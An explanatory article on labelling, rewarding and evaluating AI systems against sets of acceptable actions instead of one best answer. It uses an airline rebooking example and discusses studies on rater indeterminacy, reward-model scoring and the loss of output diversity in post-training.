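# Training and evaluating AI against sets of acceptable actions rather than one best answer

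## What is a set of acceptable actions, and how does it differ from a ranking?

Developers usually train and test AI systems against a single-winner target, which marks one response as right or best and treats every other response as worse. This works well for arithmetic but poorly for tasks that can have several good solutions, such as fixing a bug or resolving a customer's problem. For these tasks, developers can instead record the acceptable set, which contains every response or action that would be good enough for the situation, and count any of them as a success. The choice of target affects what a model learns and how well it appears to perform.

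Suppose an airline has cancelled a passenger's flight, and its customer-service assistant can do one of five things: rebook the passenger on a morning flight, rebook them on an evening flight, ask which they would prefer, refund the ticket unprompted, or do nothing. If rebooking is free and the passenger can still switch afterwards, rebooking on either flight is acceptable, and so is asking. The unprompted refund is unacceptable because it ends the trip of someone who may still want to travel, and doing nothing is unacceptable because it leaves the passenger stranded.

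Those suppositions matter because an action is acceptable only relative to a situation and its rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents that serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Under the airline's rules, the agent must list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. The acceptable set therefore includes asking to rebook, but not rebooking on the agent's own initiative. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what the customer has asked for. When a gold member complains about a cancelled flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger only if the member asks for compensation.

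### The same case in five formats

An annotator, the person who writes the training labels or the answer key, could record the flight case in any of the following ways. Each hypothetical score is the chance that the passenger would be content with the action.

| Format | The flight case in that format |
|---|---|
| One gold action | Morning flight |
| Full ranking | Morning flight, ask, evening flight, refund, do nothing |
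| Acceptable set | Morning flight, evening flight, ask (in no order) |
| Ordinal bands | Excellent: morning flight, ask. Acceptable: evening flight. Unacceptable: refund, do nothing |
| Score with a cut-off | Morning flight 0.90, ask 0.85, evening flight 0.70, refund 0.25, do nothing 0.05; cut-off 0.50 |

The gold action records only that the morning flight is right, so scoring an assistant against it marks the evening flight and doing nothing as equally wrong. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* and found 7 in which the airline's written policy allowed several defensible actions but the answer key had only one. In one of these tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". On a strict reading, a customer who changes nothing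 gets nothing. The key follows the lenient reading, and only 1 of 12 runs by three models matched it. Cao separates such tasks from those where the key's action is wrong on any reading of the policy. Those tasks need a new label, while tasks with several defensible actions need a clearer policy or more than one accepted answer.

A full ranking preserves much more, including the fact that the evening flight beats a refund, but it doesn't show that the third action is acceptable and the fourth isn't. The same order could apply if all five actions were acceptable, or if none were. The ranking also places the morning flight above asking, even if nobody cares about the difference between them.

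A set of acceptable actions shows which actions are acceptable but doesn't put them in order. Nobody can work out a ranking from the set alone, or the set from a ranking alone. If three of five actions are acceptable, twelve rankings fit that set, because the three can come in six orders and the other two can come in two. One ranking of five actions fits six sets, depending on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls, from above the top action to below the last.

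*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the set. In the simplest version, a hidden yes-or-no function marks each possible answer to a question as correct or not, and the set contains every correct answer. "Correct" here means that an answer would earn full credit, not merely that it is true. The set can be enormous. Full-marks solutions to an olympiad mathematics problem differ in approach, wording and even spacing, and a contestant needs just one of them. No annotator could list them all, so a set that large has to be defined by a rule or a test. When rewards come in degrees, Joshi and colleagues count only the answers that share the highest reward. Under the scores in the table, only the morning flight would qualify. "Any of the best answers" and "any answer that is good enough" are the same set when quality is yes or no, but they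 can differ when quality comes in degrees.

Ordinal bands are between a set and a ranking because they rank actions in different bands but not actions within the same band. Choosing the morning flight and asking the user are in the same band, so neither is ranked above the other. One boundary between bands separates unacceptable actions from acceptable ones, so the acceptable set is every action above it. Grades from one to five with no stated meaning would not show where that boundary is.

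A score with a cut-off holds the most information, provided that the scores are meaningful. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues for first learning calibrated probabilities (about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out well), then choosing the cut-off from the cost of each kind of mistake. If wrongly accepting an action costs the airline as much as wrongly rejecting one, the cut-off is 0.5 and three of the five actions pass. If wrongly accepting costs four times as much, the cut-off rises to 0.8 and the evening flight no longer passes. The airline can revise these costs without retraining the model. This approach assumes that users apply the right cut-off. Gans also shows that where they find this too burdensome, building the preference into training can work better.

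In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option. He described a chooser who instead uses a cut-off, taking an option that reaches an "aspiration level". For example, a house seller might consider any offer above $15,000 satisfactory. Simon later called this way of choosing satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". In an earlier draft (Simon, 1953), he graded offers as very satisfactory, acceptable or unsatisfactory.

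Simon raised the objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to compare them. Another was that using only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less and less. The flight assistant can see all five actions at once, so the first reply doesn't apply to it. Whether it may ignore the order within the acceptable set then depends on how much passengers gain from the better of two good actions.

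### How training uses these records

A prompt is the input to a model, here the passenger's message and the airline's rules. A response is the model's output, either text or an action such as a booking. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. An untrained assistant might take the morning flight 30% of the time and do nothing 40% of the time, and training changes these probabilities.

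In supervised fine-tuning, people write a good response to each prompt and training raises the probability of that response, so the model in effect gets one gold action per prompt. The person who wrote "morning flight" may have thought the evening flight was just as good, but the data don't record that. Because a policy's probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of the morning flight must lower the probability of something else, possibly the evening flight.

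Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct response. So annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which yields a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They usually train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. They then adjust the policy to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

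RLHF thus doesn't require one ideal answer, but it does require a winner in every comparison. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models' answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, while the preferred response names Cyril Ramaphosa and reminds the user to check a recent source. If an annotator compares the morning flight with the evening flight and picks the morning one, the label looks exactly the same, even though the evening flight is perfectly good and the answer naming Zuma is out of date. Preference pairs are fragments of a ranking, and like the full ranking they don't show which answers are acceptable. The reward model's scores don't show this either, because adding the same amount to every score would fit the comparisons equally well.

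A verifier is a test or program that decides whether a response is correct without comparing it to other responses. Some verifiers match the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, and others check whether the response achieved what it was meant to. Every response that passes counts as correct, so a verifier defines an acceptable set by a rule. For example, one of the phone-company tasks in *τ²-Bench* includes a check that the customer's phone has service at the end. A verifier accepts several answers only to the extent that its programmer thought of them. For the cancelled flight, a program could check the database for a booking to the right city on the right day. It would pass both the morning flight and the evening flight, but it would fail an assistant that had just asked the passenger a sensible question, because no new booking would exist yet.

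### Why there may be no single winner

Suppose ten annotators must each choose between the morning and the evening flight, and six pick the morning. The count alone doesn't show what the label should be, because different situations can produce the same six-to-four split.

The flights may be equally good. If the passenger has no plans that day and no annotator sees a reason to prefer either flight, the split between annotators is arbitrary. The right label is then a tie, and a model that learns to prefer the morning flight is fitting noise in the labels.

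Or the options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. For example, booking the morning flight at once secures a seat, while asking the passenger first lets them decide but risks losing the seat. A small bonus helps to tell incomparability from a tie. If two flights are equally good, adding a lounge pass to one makes it the better option. But an annotator who couldn't weigh a secure seat against letting the passenger decide may still be unable to say which is better when the morning booking comes with a lounge pass. The label should then mark both actions as acceptable without comparing them, since calling them equal would be false.

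People may also disagree. Perhaps six annotators travel for work and would refuse to arrive late, while four have small children and would refuse a dawn departure. Calling the options tied would misdescribe all ten, since each has a firm view. A developer needs to keep the share of people who gave each answer, and also which group they belong to if the system will serve one group more than the other.

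Finally, the annotator may not know which action is best. If the passenger has a meeting at noon, the morning flight is clearly best, but the annotator can't see the passenger's diary. The accurate label is "can't tell", and resolving it requires more information or a better-informed annotator. The delayed-flight task in Cao's audit is similar, because the airline may well have a definite view on when to hand out certificates, but it can't be determined from the written rules.

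In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction for human ratings. They separate real differences in how raters interpret an item from lapses of attention and from the effect of forced choice, which makes a rater pick exactly one option even when several seem right. Their alternative, response-set elicitation, asks raters to mark every reasonable option. If ten annotators are happy with either flight, each flight gets ten marks. If six accept only the morning flight and four accept only the evening flight, the flights get six and four marks. This distinguishes indifference from disagreement, which forced choice could not do. A developer has to ask a further question to tell apart a tie, incomparability and a lack of information, because an annotator would mark both options in the first two cases and might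 do so in the third.

Only the exact tie fits easily into a ranking. Classical theories of choice require that, of any two outcomes, one is better than, as good as, or worse than the other, and a tie meets that requirement. Simon listed three situations that don't: a group whose members want different things, a person whose values can't be measured on one scale (salary and climate, say, in choosing a job), and an action with several possible consequences. These correspond closely to disagreement, incomparability and not knowing. For all three, Simon proposed setting a minimum for each member, value or consequence and accepting any action that meets them all. For the two camps of annotators, the morning flight falls below the parents' minimum and the evening flight falls below the business travellers' minimum, but asking the passenger may well meet both. If no action meets every minimum, Simon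 says the chooser either lowers the minimums or looks for further options.

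## How often do people accept several answers, and what does a forced choice hide?

Marking every acceptable answer takes annotators longer than picking the best one, and the extra time is wasted if people rarely accept more than one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 20 participants in Malaysia accepted several answers. They chose Malaysia because people there can give different but equally reasonable answers to the same question. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Training a model on "1957" alone teaches it that "1963" is a worse answer.

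### Twenty participants and 107 prompts

The researchers gathered about 690,000 snippets of discussion from forums, social media and podcasts to find topics that Malaysians argue about. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote prompts on recurring topics such as religion, privacy and the use of Malay at work. It also wrote response A to each prompt, GPT-5-Nano wrote response B, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview wrote response C. The researchers wanted A to agree with the user, B to disagree and C to stay balanced, but the models often drifted from these roles, so the researchers treat the responses simply as three candidates.

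Three randomly chosen participants judged the responses to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept anywhere from none to all three of the responses. The researchers then dropped incoherent prompts and any prompt without three complete sets of ratings, which left 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. In 225 of the 321 cases where a participant judged the responses to a prompt, they accepted more than one. Chua and colleagues counted a response as having majority support if at least two of its three raters accepted it. By that measure, 85 prompts (79.4%) had two or more supported responses, 21 had exactly one, and one had none. The totals imply that all three responses had majority support for 41 prompts.

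To see what a single-winner target would have kept, the researchers then took only the most accepted response for each prompt. The table compares these wins with each response's actual support. Its last row comes from a calculation explained below.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances, out of 321 | 212 | 220 | 193 |
| Prompts with majority support | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Prompts won as the single top response | 57 | 36 | 14 |
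| Wins expected from random acceptance, ties going to the first listed | 56 | 31 | 19 |

Counting wins makes A look dominant and C look marginal, but A and C have nearly equal majority support, and B has slightly more acceptances than A. The win count omits four out of five acceptances of C because they occurred on prompts that another response won.

### How much of this would chance produce?

Suppose the participants had ignored what the responses said and accepted each one independently at random, with probability *p* = 0.649. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given response would then be 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.717. Putting 0.717 into the same formula gives an 80.5% chance that at least two of a prompt's three responses win majority support. Random acceptance would therefore have produced about 86 such prompts, and the real participants produced 85. It would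 also have given majority support to all three responses in about 39 prompts, compared with the actual 41.

The 79.4% therefore follows from a 65% acceptance rate alone. It is not evidence that participants converged on the same several responses, though Chua and colleagues interpret it that way when they describe "coexisting consensus". In the same calculation, the share of prompts with two or more supported responses rises from 50% at 50% acceptance to 97% at 80% acceptance.

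A had 57 wins, but most of its lead probably comes from being listed first. In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, and the paper describes the tie-breaking rule as "arbitrary". Many standard software functions return the first of several equal maximums. If responses were accepted at random and ties went to the first one listed, A would get about 56 wins, B about 31 and C about 19, which is close to what the study reported. The winners' average acceptances also fit this explanation, at 2.60 for A, 2.75 for B and 2.79 for C. A's average would be lowest under this rule because A can win with a tie, while C has to beat both of the others outright.

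This weakens the study's account of one response dominating, but if anything it strengthens the case against single-winner labels. A reward model trained on those 107 winners would learn to score DeepSeek's answers higher, even though participants accepted GPT-5-Nano's slightly more often.

Chua and colleagues tested for indiscriminate acceptance by checking whether people who accepted more responses more often accepted ones without majority support. They found no such link (a correlation of −0.09 across the 20 participants), but this doesn't rule out random acceptance. People accepting at random would show no link either, because each acceptance would have about an 88% chance of being a majority-supported response, however many they accepted.

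The study's own totals allow a better check. The 107 winners had 286 acceptances between them, which is possible only if all three raters accepted the same response in at least 73 prompts. In 23 prompts there were at least two such responses, so raters unanimously accepted at least 96 responses. The remaining totals imply that they unanimously rejected at least 24. By chance, those counts would be about 88 and 14. Two raters judging the same response agreed between 58% and 68% of the time, compared with 54% by chance. Raters also rejected all three responses in only 6 of 321 cases, compared with about 14 by chance. So they did respond to what they read, and they agreed with each other more than chance would predict, though perhaps not by much.

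Their written reasons suggest the same. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted B, which gave practical advice on corporate life. Two also accepted C because it explained the tension between a national language and the habits of private business. Those two seem to have considered both answers and judged them good, although this is one of four examples the researchers chose to illustrate their point.

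Even so, these participants usually accepted several answers when they were free to, and keeping one winner per prompt usually discarded another response that most raters had accepted. It is unclear how far this applies to other tasks, because the prompts were about contested values, capable models wrote all the responses, and the instructions said that there was no single correct answer. People grading arithmetic, for example, would accept far fewer answers.

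Chua and colleagues think 79% is probably an underestimate, since some participants judged issues from another region or ethnic group and may have missed what was reasonable in an answer. Panels of three can also overestimate acceptance. If only 40% of the population would accept a response, at least two of three random raters will still accept it 35% of the time.

### What a forced choice loses

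Participants in the Malaysian study did not have to name a single favourite. The researchers calculated the winners afterwards, so they did not measure whether forced choices can create false agreement, as they further claim. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work that proposed response-set elicitation, works out what happens when raters do have to choose.

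The researchers study the use of one language model to judge another's output, for example to flag toxic comments. Developers usually decide whether to trust such a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. But a person may find more than one rating reasonable, which the researchers call rating indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, traces it to two causes. First, an item can be ambiguous because the rater lacks context. For example, "nice work, genius" could be praise or an insult, depending on which colleague says it. Second, the concept being rated can be vague. Whether mild swearing counts as toxic depends on what "toxic" means, and the instructions may not make that clear.

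A rater with two options can hold one of three response sets. They may accept only "toxic", accept only "not toxic", or accept either. Guerdan and colleagues connect these sets to forced choices with a matrix, which gives the probability that someone with a certain response set picks a certain option when they have to pick one. If people who accept either label choose at random, the matrix looks like this:

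| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "toxic" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks "not toxic" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose that 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 30% accept either. The share who pick "toxic" is then 0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.5, which is 45%. Going back from the 45% to the response sets is impossible, because very different groups lead to it:

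| Group of raters | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Pick "toxic" when forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Mixed | 30% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Flexible | 0% | 10% | 90% | 45% | 90% |

Forced choices make the divided group look identical to the flexible one. Asking more raters the same question wouldn't tell the two groups apart, and knowing the matrix wouldn't either, because all three groups in the example have the same matrix.

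Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning each possible response set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, that requires adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This gets unwieldy with more options, since five grades allow 31 response sets. Where a task can't be fully specified, they recommend asking raters to mark every reasonable option.

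The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings. A moderation team might want to remove any comment that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic. It should then remove the comment in the mixed and flexible groups and leave it up in the divided one. If it went by forced choices, it would leave the comment up in every group. A team that worries more about censorship might require a larger share of raters. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the ratings should choose this threshold, but that with forced choices the outcome depends on how each rater happens to break a tie.

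The researchers tested 9 commercial language models as candidate judges on 11 real rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. For each of several measures of agreement with people, they picked the judge that scored best, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property is. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by agreement on response sets.

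Forced choices can mislead because people and models break ties differently. A judge may accept exactly the same labels as people do and still look unreliable, because it tends to pick "toxic" when either label would do and they tend to pick "not toxic". A judge can also match people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about which labels are reasonable. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models and found a toxicity task where Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choices. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model would also accept the positive label after picking the negative one ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

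The 31% is a worst case, and it rests partly on simulation. Because the existing datasets recorded only forced choices, the researchers had to assume what share of the people who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the models and assumed that the share was the same for every item in a task. If people rarely find two labels reasonable, forced choices do much less damage. In the earlier version, one measure that compares the whole spread of forced choices, not just the most common one, did nearly as well as response sets until that share reached 20% to 30%.

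The earlier version also describes a way to correct old data without re-rating all of it. Researchers can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample, estimate how forced choices relate to response sets, and apply the estimate to the rest. With 100 items rated both ways, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

### Indifference and conflict

Someone who resists choosing between options may be indifferent, or may care a great deal and be torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, built a model that distinguishes these cases. In it, one person judges options by several priorities, whose weights add up to one.

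For any pair of options, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each side separately, giving totals *s*₊ and *s*₋. Their sum, *r* = *s*₊ + *s*₋, measures how much the choice matters to the person, and their difference, *κ* = *s*₊ − *s*₋, measures how far the evidence favours one side. If *r* is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If *r* is high enough but the size of *κ* is less than a set fraction of *r*, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a preference.

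Take the cancelled flight again and give equal weight to securing a seat and to letting the passenger decide. With invented numbers, and both thresholds at 0.25, the model gives:

| Comparison | Evidence for each side | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the morning flight, or do nothing | 0.80 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Prefers booking |
| Book the morning flight, or ask first | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflict |
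| Morning or evening flight, for a passenger with no plans | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two options' scores. It gives each option a 50% chance both for booking versus asking and for the two flights, so it doesn't distinguish a hard choice from a trivial one. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and related formulas are a special case of their model. In this case, both thresholds are zero, each decision can be judged without regard to any other, and indecision is only noise.

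Neither indifference nor conflict shows that the options are acceptable. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers. Few people would call either outcome of the second choice good enough. An annotator who reports conflict is only comparing the two options, so a developer who wants the acceptable set still has to ask whether each one is acceptable. The tie labels in some preference datasets have the same limitation.

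There is some evidence that people feel this kind of indecision and will report it. Flanigan and Si cite kidney-allocation experiments by McElfresh and colleagues (2021), in which participants often chose "undecided" when they had that option. They also cite Rosas and colleagues (2019), who found that many people reported feeling conflicted as they judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others.

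Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews that Keswani and colleagues (2025) had conducted about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would gain 10 years and had a dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Each interview covered three such choices, and 18 of the 20 people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. Eight showed signs on two or more of the choices. The signs also included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud, so the 18 probably include some who had little trouble deciding.

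### What happens when people can say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si then used simulated people to find out what harm forced choices do. Each simulated person had five priorities with randomly drawn weights and had to choose between candidates for some benefit, each described by five features. A learning program presented one comparison at a time, selected as likely to be informative, and estimated the weights from the answers. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of weights.

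In one experiment, the program assumed that answers followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the simulated people departed from it whenever they were indifferent or conflicted. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority that favoured one candidate, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

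The decisions based on those estimates were mostly fine. The average loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available candidates, was 0.5% for coin-tossers, 1.1% for people who followed their top priority and 2.6% for people who favoured their own kind. The worst single decision in each group had a much larger loss, at 21%, 17% and 39% respectively. Given these numbers, a developer who cares about typical performance might reasonably accept forced choices, but one who is allocating kidneys might not.

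In another experiment, some simulated people could say that they were undecided, and the program learned from that answer. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that runs up to 2. The error was 0.16 when people always chose and behaved exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, and 0.34 when the program discarded every comparison on which someone was undecided. The program that used indecision needed about 25 questions to get the error below 0.05, which is few enough to ask a real person.

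A program learns more from "I can't decide" than from a decision. Indecision shows that the two sides nearly balance, which limits the possible weights from both directions, while picking the left-hand option shows only that the evidence leans left, whether slightly or overwhelmingly. The advantage disappeared only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

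Offering separate answers for "I don't mind" and "I'm torn", rather than a single "undecided" answer, made almost no difference to the speed of learning. The distinction may still matter to whoever uses the result. If the passenger doesn't mind which flight they take, the assistant can pick one, but if they are torn, they may well want to choose themselves.

These gains depend on simulated people who report their indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si note that real annotators might overuse an "undecided" button to save effort. They also expect smaller gains when questions come in random order, because the learning program in the simulations could choose the comparisons where indecision was most informative.

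Letting people say they are undecided also doesn't help with priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose an airline has one spare seat today and another tomorrow, and Ana and Ben both want a seat each day. A manager cares above all that each of them gets a seat, but very slightly favours Ana, a relative. When asked only about today, the manager can't apply the main priority, because giving Ana the seat is right if Ben gets tomorrow's and wrong if Ana gets that one too. The two possibilities cancel out, so the manager chooses Ana out of slight favouritism. The same happens with tomorrow's seat, so a program that learns from these answers gives Ana both seats.

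Flanigan and Si prove that for priorities like this one, no number of such comparisons can reveal how much weight the person gives them, so learning that weight would take a different kind of question. For priorities that do affect the comparisons, Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights. Marking acceptable actions case by case has the same problem. The manager would accept either Ana or Ben today and either one tomorrow, but would not accept giving Ana both seats.

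## What does a reward model learn when every comparison must have a winner?

How much forced choices distort a reward model's scores depends on the formula that links those scores to people's choices.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a reward model gives response A the score *a* and response B the score *b*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

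Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. It does this by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predict the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard loss, which for a winner with score *w* and a loser with score *l* is

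log(1 + exp(*l* − *w*))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. Because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, a single label always raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, however similar the responses are. Only labels that favor the other response push the scores back together.

Say 100 annotators compare a morning flight with an evening flight, both acceptable, and 60 pick the morning. If the morning flight's score leads by *g*, the average loss is

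0.6 × log(1 + exp(−*g*)) + 0.4 × log(1 + exp(*g*))

This is lowest when the formula predicts the observed 60%, at *g* = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. If the annotators had split evenly, the best lead would have been zero. A reward model can therefore learn from forced choices that two answers are equally good, if people's arbitrary choices cancel out.

Few datasets have 100 labels for one pair, so in practice random choices have to cancel out across many similar pairs. Over thousands of examples, they mostly do. But if annotators who would accept either answer tend to pick the longer one, that habit doesn't cancel out, and the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

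The lead also reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose two flights are identical except that one is a dollar cheaper, and 99 of 100 passengers pick the cheaper one. Its learned lead is ln 99, or about 4.6. If 90 of 100 prefer the more expensive flight to an unwanted refund, its lead over the refund is ln 9, or about 2.2. The score gap between two acceptable actions is then about twice the gap between an acceptable action and an unacceptable one.

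### Why the scores have no zero point

If a developer adds the same constant *c* to the scores of both responses, the loss depends on (*l* + *c*) − (*w* + *c*), which is still *l* − *w*. Every prediction and every loss stays the same. The three sets of scores below therefore fit any collection of comparisons between the five airline actions equally well:

| Action | Scores | Plus 3 | Minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
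| Morning flight | 2.2 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Ask | 1.7 | 4.7 | −1.3 |
| Evening flight | 0.8 | 3.8 | −2.2 |
| Refund | −1.1 | 1.9 | −4.1 |
| Do nothing | −2.9 | 0.1 | −5.9 |
| Actions above zero | 3 | 5 | 0 |

More comparisons wouldn't help choose between the columns. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 2 might go with a good answer to one question and a useless answer to another.

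Liu and colleagues note that developers deal with this either by normalising the scores or by reading them only as comparisons. Normalisation sets a zero point, but that point doesn't mark the threshold of acceptability. For instance, if a developer sets the average score for each prompt to zero, half of a set of excellent answers may score below zero.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, because people can reasonably judge the same response in different ways. Part of the training requires a target score for each response, which preference pairs don't provide, so the researchers chose targets centred on zero and one point apart. Every winner gets 0.5 and every loser gets −0.5. An excellent response therefore gets a negative target if it loses to another excellent one, and a useless response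 gets a positive target if it beats another useless one.

A reward model can pick the best of sixteen draft replies to a stranded passenger, but its score alone can't show whether that draft is good enough to send or whether the airline should pass the passenger to a person. This limitation doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the highest-scoring response, because adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change which one is highest.

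### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

A lead of 0.405 is small, and few people would object if the assistant offered the morning flight 60% of the time. But the next stage of training can amplify this lead until the assistant offers that flight almost every time.

In that stage, the developer adjusts the policy to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every response the same probability as the starting model, and grows as the two move apart. The number β sets how heavily the distance counts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. Any constant added to every score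 cancels out in the rescaling.

For the two flights, the solution multiplies the starting odds by exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The morning flight then takes 98.3% of the probability the two flights share. The table shows the favoured answer's share for other splits and other values of β, again with equal starting odds:

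| β | Annotators split 55/45 | 60/40 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 99.97% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, but the trained model would still use one of them nearly all the time.

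Chance alone can produce such a lead. If ten annotators each toss a coin to choose between two equally good answers, they split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time. A reward model that fitted such a split exactly would give one answer a lead of at least 0.405, and the policy would then choose that answer at least 98% of the time, even though nobody preferred it.

The starting model can make this result less extreme. If it favoured the evening flight by nine to one, the morning flight would end up with 87%, not 98%. Real training also tends to stop short of the mathematical optimum. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained substantially less reward than was possible for the distance they moved from the starting model. An actual policy may therefore not reach the 98% that is optimal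 under the objective.

A passenger who would be happy with either flight loses nothing when the assistant nearly always offers the morning one. Such a strong preference becomes a problem when someone samples the model repeatedly. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will solve it. If the policy chooses the classical approach 98.3% of the time, there is a 76% chance that sixteen attempts will all use it. If the policy keeps the 60/40 split, that chance is about 0.03%.

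### How much variety do models lose?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied a model's responses were at each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the weights from every stage, and tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each version gave 16 responses to each prompt. To measure variety in meaning, they converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between the lists.

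The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think and Instruct models went through fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

| Models | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
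|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct models, DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that were left. In the Think models, it removed only 4 of 38. The models' responses narrowed in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the Think models' variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

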